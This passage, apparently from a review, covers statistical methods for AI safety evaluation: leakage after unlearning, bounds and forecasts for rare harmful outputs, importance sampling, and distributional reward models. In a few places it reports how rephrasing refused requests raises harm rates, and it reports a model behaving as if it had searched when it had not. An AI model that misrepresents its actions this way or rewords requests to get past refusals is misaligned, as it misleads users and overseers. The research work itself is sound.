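E stands for the expected value, the average over many repetitions of the procedure. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 10% chance of scoring 0.8. The average score for one answer is 0.26. The chance that ten answers all score 0.2 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so leak@10 is 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.8, or about 0.59. If every score is 0 or 1, leak@k is the same as pass@k with leaks counted instead of successes, and the same method can estimate both from a larger set of attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues extended that method to scores between 0 and 1.

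They drew 200 answers per question and calculated leak@k for values of k up to 128. For TOFU they replaced word overlap with a model that decides whether an answer implies the correct one. The results below are for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
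| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

Leakage rose with k for every method. One reason is that a method can suppress the first token of an answer the model was supposed to forget without removing the rest. In one of the paper's examples, greedy decoding avoids the first token of the secret answer. If sampling picks that token, the model gives the next ones much higher probability and completes the answer.

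On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it grew clearly with no top-p cut-off, even at temperature 0.2. The most probable token often has more than 20% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.2 usually leaves only that token, which makes sampling close to greedy decoding. An evaluator who samples hundreds of answers with a strict cut-off may therefore learn little more than from one greedy answer.

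Greedy testing was better at comparing methods than at showing whether they worked. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stayed the same in almost all of their tests, across decoding settings and values of k, and matched the greedy ranking. Their table includes an exception, where LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO up to k = 64 but more at k = 128.

A low score can also come from a broken model. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% however many samples the researchers drew, close to the 25% expected from guessing once. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It produced gibberish when asked to answer in its own words. The model leaked nothing, but it was also useless for questions on the subject.

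### Why a maximum needs a baseline

The last row of the TOFU table is a baseline for interpreting the others. It shows a model trained like the original, but without data on the authors that the other models were supposed to forget. Its measured leakage still rose from 16.9% with one sample to 62.2% with 128, because some guesses are right and the automatic grader sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

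Between one sample and 128, NPO's leakage rises by 54 points, but the retrained model's rises by 45. Most of the apparent return of memory in NPO's curve would therefore have appeared without any retained knowledge. The gap between the two models at the same k, which is 4 points for one sample and 12 points for 128, still needs explaining. GradDiff exceeds the retrained model by 9 and 21 points. Both methods seem to leave some knowledge behind. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the retrained model at every value of k in the paper, so their rising curves are not evidence that they failed.

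Lucky guesses raise leak@k just as they raise pass@k. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer by luck, and another has a 5% chance because it remembers something. After 20 samples, the chances of at least one right answer are 18% and 64%. After 128 they are 72% and nearly 100%, and after 500 both are above 99%. If k is large enough, any model that can guess the answer will look as if it remembers it, so without a baseline, a high leak@k could come from either luck or memory.

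Two examples from the paper show how the comparison works for single questions. For the question about the author born in Tel Aviv, the most revealing of 128 answers from the retrained model was still "Amos Golan", while the model unlearned with NPO produced "Moshe Ben-David". An invented name is hard to guess, so this is good evidence that NPO had not removed it. The other question, from the news-article benchmark MUSE-News, asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. Several unlearned models gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples, but so did the retrained one. Someone who guessed that only the last digit had changed would have nine numbers to choose from, so the unlearned models' correct answers don't show whether they remembered it.

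Reisizadeh and colleagues define success as low leakage with one sample and slow growth as more are drawn. By this standard, several unlearned models do better than the model that never saw the data, but scoring below that baseline is not necessarily an improvement. A model that gives the right answer less often than one that never saw the data has learned to avoid the answer, which is different from forgetting it. RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method, has the lowest scores in the table. During training, it repeatedly samples answers, uses an automatic score to find those that leak, and trains the model against them. Its low scores partly reflect training on the same kind of measure, so a test with new questions and a different grader would be more convincing.

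A retrained model is easy to make for TOFU, because the knowledge comes from a short extra round of training. Nobody is likely to retrain a large commercial model from scratch just to test whether it has forgotten one author's books. An easier test would use questions whose answers are long random strings, which no model could guess, but it would measure only memory of such strings.

For refusals, the judge's false alarms have the same effect as lucky guesses. An evaluator can measure how often they occur by running the judge on thousands of replies that people have confirmed to be safe, then calculating how many requests it would wrongly flag with the same number of samples per request. If it would flag 15% of requests even when every reply was safe, Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% would mean very little, but Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% would still be alarming.

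Whether the maximum is the right measure depends on what a single bad output can do. One reply containing a home address or a copied chapter does harm as soon as the wrong person sees it. A fact that appears once among 64 conflicting answers is much less useful, because a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one is right. For such facts, the share of samples that give the correct answer is more informative than whether any sample does. It is better still to check whether the correct answer is the most common one, since that is the answer someone would get by asking repeatedly and taking a vote.

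## How can harms too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

A company may test a new model on a few thousand prompts and then use it to answer billions. A harm that occurs once in a million replies will probably not appear in the test, though users would encounter it every day. If the test finds no harm, evaluators can calculate how high the rate of harm could still be. To learn more, they have to extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to failing, or make failures more common in the test and then adjust the estimate to account for this.

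### What a clean test shows

Suppose that every test has the same probability p of a harmful output, and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 0.1%, so the result is compatible with 1,000 harmful outputs in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests with no harmful outputs.

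*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to public safety benchmarks. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 requests in StrongREJECT and a 59% chance of passing all 520 in AdvBench. The largest benchmark in the review has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect result on it still leaves an upper bound of one in 701 on the failure rate.

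The true rate could also be zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero whenever the sample contains no harmful outputs. A single failure is much more informative, since one failure in 3,000 tests gives a 95% lower bound of about one in 58,000 and a 95% upper bound of about one in 630.

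The 3/n rule also assumes that the judge catches every harmful output. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The tests must be random draws from the kind of use the bound is meant to cover, so 3,000 clean replies to ordinary users give no bound on the rate of harmful replies to attackers. Drawing 30 replies to each of 100 prompts does not give 3,000 independent tests. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that the 100 include none, however many replies the evaluator draws.

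### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A count of zero failures leaves out how close each prompt came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information. They measure the per-prompt harm probability of each test prompt, and from the highest values they forecast three quantities for a deployment with n prompts:

- worst-query risk, the highest per-prompt harm probability among the n prompts
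- behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose harm probability is above a chosen threshold
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two deployments with the same aggregate risk can differ completely on the other two:

| 10,000 prompts | One prompt at 50%, the rest at zero | Every prompt at 0.007% |
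|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.007% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | About 50% |

To make a forecast, the researchers first turn each harm probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one half becomes 0.37. They take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each one, what share of all prompts would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, that share is about one in 1,000 for the top score and one in 100 for the tenth. Then they fit a straight line through the ten points:

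ln(share of prompts) = aψ + b

To estimate the worst-query risk for a deployment of n prompts, they set the share of prompts to 1/n, read ψ off the line, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), which cannot exceed 1. The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts at the chosen threshold. To estimate the aggregate risk, they simulate deployments, using the measured probabilities for common prompts and the line for rarer ones.

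If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has been multiplied by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for the riskiest in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in the test produces harm once in 10,000 tries, but the riskiest in deployment is forecast to produce it about once in 60.

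Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel with an analogy to the way a model's prediction error falls as training grows. The analogy motivates the choice but doesn't prove it, so confidence in the method depends on how well it does in tests.

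### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts about each, and the researchers calculated how likely four models from Anthropic were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked it against 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses the average and spread of all the scores instead of the ten highest.

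For worst-query risk, the straight-line fit had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. The straight-line fit underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the settings.

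An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. If 72% of the errors were at most one power of ten, the others must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. So a typical forecast was useful, but more than a quarter were badly wrong. Most of the probabilities in this test were very small, so an error of this size might be the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion.

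The line had a larger advantage for behaviour frequency, where its average error was 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 prompts, the errors were 1.3 and 2.5.

The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the riskiest test prompt would remain the riskiest gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. This was an easier task, since the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts and the highest probabilities were often large. Measuring small probabilities also requires many samples. By the 3/n rule, a prompt with no harmful reply in 100 could still have a harm probability of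 3%.

A forecast based on ten prompts is sensitive to luck. In the example with powers of ten, suppose the riskiest prompt in 1,000 had a harm probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴. The forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from one in 60 to one in 3,000. A line through ten points moves less than a line through two, but it is still sensitive to luck. When Jones and colleagues averaged their behaviour-frequency forecasts over many random test sets, the error halved, which suggests that much of it came from the random choice of test prompts.

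### Forecasts on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used 85,601 prompts labelled toxic in the collection and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size.

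Forty-four prompts is a small test set, and Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100, but forecasts from larger sets were also wrong. For a similar offensive-word score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000, each time for a deployment ten times as large. With 5,000 test prompts, it was also too high for three of the four other measures tested, such as reply length. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that a line through ten points tends to be too high even when the tail is perfectly straight, which fits the low share of underestimates in the original experiment. This upward bias is not a dependable safety margin, because the shape of the tail can lower the forecast by more than the bias raises it.

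The most dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss that kind 90% of the time, and the line will then describe only ordinary prompts. A deployment of 90,000 prompts will include about nine of the dangerous kind. In the experiment on dangerous substances, one model, following one instruction, wrote all the prompts about a given substance, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts.

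Checking that the test prompts resemble the deployment prompts overall isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two sets of prompts are almost identical by two standard measures of similarity, the risk of their worst prompts can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. They propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

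Forecasts of this kind need accurate harm probabilities for single prompts, and direct sampling is expensive when those are small. Angell and colleagues, who drew 10,000 replies per request in their main experiment, also tested a cheaper method called importance sampling. They draw replies from a variant of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often. Then they correct for the alteration:

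estimated harm probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the variant's replies, and h is 1 if the judge labels a reply harmful and 0 if not. P is the probability that the original model gives that reply, and Q is the probability that the variant does. If the variant gives a reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance has a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose a model has two possible harmful replies to a prompt, and an evaluator draws 500 replies from the variant:

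| | Original model (P) | Variant (Q) | Weight (P/Q) | Expected number in 500 | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply A | 0.009% | 5% | 0.0018 | 25 | 0.045 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.001% | 15% | 0.000067 | 75 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.01%, the correct total. If the evaluator drew 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

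On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 samples from the variant usually gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original model. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and the method helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

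In principle, a single reply could be enough to estimate the probability of harm, however rare the harm is. An ideal variant of the model would give only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model, so every weight would equal that probability. But building this variant would require already knowing which replies are harmful and how probable they are.

With a real variant, the estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every harmful reply the original can, but a single estimate may still be far off. Suppose the original model in the example also gives a third harmful reply, C, 0.01% of the time, and the variant gives it only 0.001% of the time. In 99.5% of runs of 500 samples, C will not appear, and the estimate will be about half of the true 0.02%. In the other 0.5%, C appears with a weight of 10 and adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, a hundred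 times the true figure. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the variant close to the original model and searching for the version whose estimates should vary least.

Judge errors can cause similar jumps. In the two-reply example, the variant refuses 80% of the time and the original model 99.99%, so a refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a sample of 500 replies, it adds 0.25 percentage points to the estimate, which is 25 times the true harm probability. Reviewers should therefore check the flagged replies with the largest weights first.

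The smallest estimates are also the least tested. When Angell and colleagues compared the two methods, they left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples. By the 3/n rule, such requests could have any harm probability up to 0.03%. For one request to Phi-4, they estimate a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

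Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This matters little when a model only writes text on an isolated computer, but more when an agent has real tools. A variant built to misbehave would then need strict containment.

### The same request in other words

Cheaper estimates made it possible to study how wording affects risk. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites generally kept the meaning and contained no tricks to get around safety training. One of the requests asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes:

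| Model | Harm probability, original wording | Harm probability, riskiest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The highest of 25 uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites were riskier. With 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the riskiest rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most users would not choose the riskiest of 25 wordings by chance, but someone who kept rephrasing a refused request could find it without knowing anything about jailbreaks.

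A harm probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the request as a whole, and precise measurement of that one wording doesn't help. Evaluators need estimates for many wordings. If F is the share of prompts with a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is

1 − Fⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds a given risk level, for example, 2,000 new prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues measured F on 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and predicted the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately. Because the split was random, nearly every request had rewrites in both groups, so this tested predictions for new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also can't predict a risk higher than that of the riskiest prompt already measured, because F is 1 above that level and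 the predicted chance of a riskier prompt is therefore zero. Predicting higher risks would take an extrapolation like the straight-line fit, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues relied on.

### From test prompts to real traffic

OpenAI has tested forecasts against real traffic using a different method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write it again. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, then counted the same kinds in real use after release. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

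The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the simulated service and the real one, since using older conversations had a much smaller effect. A statistical bound such as 3/n accounts only for random sampling error, so it does not cover this kind of error.

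Using real conversations makes a test more representative, but the test can still be too small to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. As future work, they suggest oversampling conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling applied to prompts.

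Suppose questions about weapons make up one conversation in 1,000, and an evaluator samples 50,000 of them along with 50,000 other conversations. Five failures among the weapons questions would mean a failure rate of one in 10,000 for those questions, or one in 10 million across all traffic. A plain random sample would need about 50 million conversations to find five such failures. But if the other 50,000 conversations contain no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000. The method can therefore measure very small risks in the categories an evaluator chooses to check, but it leaves the uncertainty about everything else almost unchanged.

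Automated searches for dangerous prompts have a similar limit. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered them, so it gave an estimate of exactly zero. An evaluator should not treat such a zero as evidence of safety. An earlier method that works on the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that overestimates may be preferable in an audit of catastrophic risks, while a user who suffers from false alarms may prefer a less biased method.

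### Models that outsiders cannot open

Outside evaluators of a closed model usually can't use Angell and colleagues' method, because it requires the model's weights and the probabilities of whole replies under both the model and its variant. Jones and colleagues' forecast can work from samples alone, but it needs very many samples per prompt.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies, and applies it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. An evaluator might find the 10% of prompts with the most extreme replies, generate variations whose replies are still that extreme, and then find the most extreme 10% of those. If 30% of the prompts in the resulting group produce replies that exceed the final threshold, the estimated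 probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate.

Eshra and colleagues measured how often these two models gave extremely long replies, which waste computing power but aren't harmful in the way that weapons advice is. Length also rises gradually, so it can guide the search before any reply is long enough to count as a failure. A judge that only marks replies as safe or harmful would provide no guidance until the first failure. The prompts were strings of tokens from an artificial random process, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

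Each of these studies covers part of the problem. Jones and colleagues tested commercial models on machine-written prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum tested open models on real prompts, and Angell and colleagues tested small open models on a benchmark and rewrites of it. A developer could test both methods on real traffic by recording its forecasts before a release and comparing them with the failures users then encounter, as OpenAI did for more common failures. This would check only forecasts of failures frequent enough to count after release. A forecast for a catastrophe expected once in 10 billion conversations would still depend on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape far beyond anything observed.

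## What does a single reward score or judge's grade stand for?

The estimates so far depend on each output having one score. But people often disagree about the same reply, and a judge gives some probability to every grade on its scale. A reward model's score combines many people's opinions into one number, and a judge's grade is usually its most probable verdict. Both numbers summarise a distribution, so either can mislead even before anyone averages over outputs.

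### From comparisons to scores

The comparisons behind most reward models are people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the choices to scores. If replies a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a score above which a reply is good enough.

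*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula amounts to assuming that a person's opinion of a reply is its score plus a random error, with the same spread of errors for every reply. Disagreement can then show up only as a small gap between scores. If 60% of people prefer a to b, the gap is 0.41, whether everyone finds the replies nearly equal or 60% love a and 40% hate it.

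### A small loss for most people and a large gain for a few

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on customers' choices would lead the chatbot to mention the grant less, which would be slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

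The paper suggests that 80% of users might be high-income, but gives no figures for gains and losses. Suppose that seeing the information costs each of those users 1 point, compared with a reply that leaves it out, and gives each of the others 10 points:

| Effect of showing the information | Value |
|---|---|
| Mode | −1 |
| Median | −1 |
| Mean | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2 |
| Share of raters who prefer to see it | 20% |
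| Its Bradley–Terry score, relative to hiding it | ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 |

The reward model ranks hiding the information higher, although showing it does more good on average. If the gain for low-income students were 10,000 points, the score would still be −1.39, because each rater only says which reply is better, not by how much. If the gain were 3 points, the comparisons would again be the same, but the mean would be −0.2 and hiding the information would be better on average. It is therefore impossible to tell from the comparisons alone which reply has the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even with unlimited comparisons.

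Numerical ratings would solve this problem. A model trained to minimise squared error on honest ratings would learn the mean of +1.2. But averaging ratings assumes that one person's 10 points are worth the same as another's, which is hard to check.

### Ranking by Borda count

The median agrees with the reward model in the student-aid example, but with more than two replies it may not. What the scores follow in general is the Borda count, named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply:

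BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model scores one reply above another exactly when that reply has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score, so the result holds only approximately for real reward models.

Suppose raters fall into two groups that value three replies differently:

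| Reply | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Median | Mean | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 60% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 70% |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 20% |

A has the highest median, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do. If nobody had compared anything with C, A would have come first. A reply's rank therefore depends partly on which other replies are in the training data.

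B also has the highest mean here, but only by coincidence. If the 60% valued A at 10 instead of 3, A's mean would rise to 6.4, the highest of the three. No rater's order of preference would change, so the reward model would still rank B first. The majority preference and the mean would then favour the same reply in every pair, and the reward model's ranking would differ from both.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A would win.

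The Borda count can also be calculated by ranking all the replies according to each rater's own values, then averaging a reply's percentile rank over the raters. It neglects strong feelings because a rater whose future depends on a reply can only move it to the top of their own list, which a rater who slightly prefers it can also do. This is a fault in the student-aid case, but it may be a protection in others, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

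Comparison scores do rank replies by their mean when raters' deviations from each reply's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. The condition holds, for example, if personal taste adds independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread to every reply. It fails in the student-aid example because one of the replies divides the raters.

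Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data in which the outputs were numbers from 0 to 1. All raters valued an output below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the raters valued it at twice its number and half at 0, so the mean kept rising smoothly to 1. The learned scores followed the Borda count rather than the mean. The Borda count ranks the output with the highest mean level with one that every rater valued at 0.45.

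The same problem affects model leaderboards. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that LM Arena, a public website, ranks models from users' comparisons. If some users prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, a single Bradley–Terry fit treats their differences as noise around a shared ranking.

A reward score may also reflect what raters choose when they don't read carefully. If 80% of raters choose the longer of two replies, they may think it is better, or they may choose longer replies by default. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any set of true rewards can fit the same comparisons if the raters' default choices could be anything. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would then identify the true rewards.

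### Reward models that predict a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data "hidden context". To detect it, they train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each reply. One version predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve, and uses

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

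where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The other version, which they call categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which a scores higher than b, counting ties as half.

They tried both on a public data set from Anthropic. For half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful reply, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers combined the halves without telling the reward model which was which. Then they gave it pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful one higher:

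| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

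On the combined data, the categorical model with the 0.01 quantile cut the rate to 13.4%, from 25.1% with the standard model. This improvement came entirely from using the quantile, since the categorical model did worse than the standard one when its mean was used instead. Changing the model also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points.

The quantile works here because the two sets of raters judged different things. One prompt was a request for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The bell-curve model gave the harmful reply a higher mean than the refusal, but also a larger spread. Suppose the harmful reply has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 0.01 quantiles are about −2.0 and −0.2, so the refusal scores higher by that measure.

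Predicted spread can also reveal that a data set mixes different aims. The total variance splits into variance between replies and variance within each reply, as it does with prompts and draws in a benchmark. The bell-curve model attributed 89% of the variance to differences between replies when trained on the helpfulness data, 77% when trained on the harmlessness data and only 53% when trained on both.

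These 2023 results show which of two given replies the reward models scored higher, and a chatbot trained on those scores might behave differently. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 17.6% on the same test for a different method. This method keeps a varied set of reward functions, each of which satisfies a different combination of raters' choices, and averages their scores. Using the 10th percentile of the set instead of the average lowered the rate to 15.0%. The paper also lists results for the distributional models, but every figure is identical to the 2023 one, so they were probably copied rather than independently replicated.

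Another method in the same comparison shows that using a low quantile isn't enough by itself. The method samples many reward functions that are plausible under the Bradley–Terry formula, so their spread reflects uncertainty about one shared set of preferences. Switching from the average to the 10th percentile hardly changed how often it preferred harmful replies (28.3% to 27.8%), but reduced its accuracy on helpfulness from 67.5% to 50.4%, which is about chance.

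A low quantile doesn't settle the student-aid case either. If hiding the information is worth 0 to everyone, showing it is worth −1 to some people and +10 to others, and the 0.01 quantile favours hiding it. If showing it is worth 0 to everyone, hiding it is worth +1 to some and −10 to others, and the 0.01 quantile favours showing it. Both descriptions fit the same comparisons and give the same difference in means, 1.2 points. Someone has to choose which reply is the baseline, because the comparisons don't determine it.

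### How people's ratings actually split

A bell curve describes opinion poorly if raters form separate camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines HelpSteer2, a data set in which several people rated each reply from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of replies had ratings at least two points apart, 28% had ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, where several people compared the same two replies, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 46% of pairs. Raters disagreed less about harmlessness, with full agreement on 87% of examples.

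Some of the clusters are probably accidental, since each reply has only a few ratings. If three raters each chose 2, 3 or 4 at random, their ratings would include both a 2 and a 4 but no 3 22% of the time. The mix of low and high ratings is less likely to be due to chance.

The paper's own reward model can represent separate camps of raters. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the predicted distribution. Its predictions had separate clusters for 38% of replies on which raters roughly agreed, 56% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The model detects disagreement to some extent, but it also often predicts separate camps where raters roughly agreed. For ratings of correctness, a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every reply came closer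 to people's ratings on two of the three measures.

The predicted spread was more useful for deciding which comparisons to skip than for choosing between replies. When the model could skip the 30% of helpfulness comparisons where it was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. When it had to choose a reply every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean added less than 0.4 points. An ordinary reward model could also skip pairs with nearly equal scores, so the first result doesn't prove that predicting a whole distribution is necessary.

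### When can comparisons reveal the spread?

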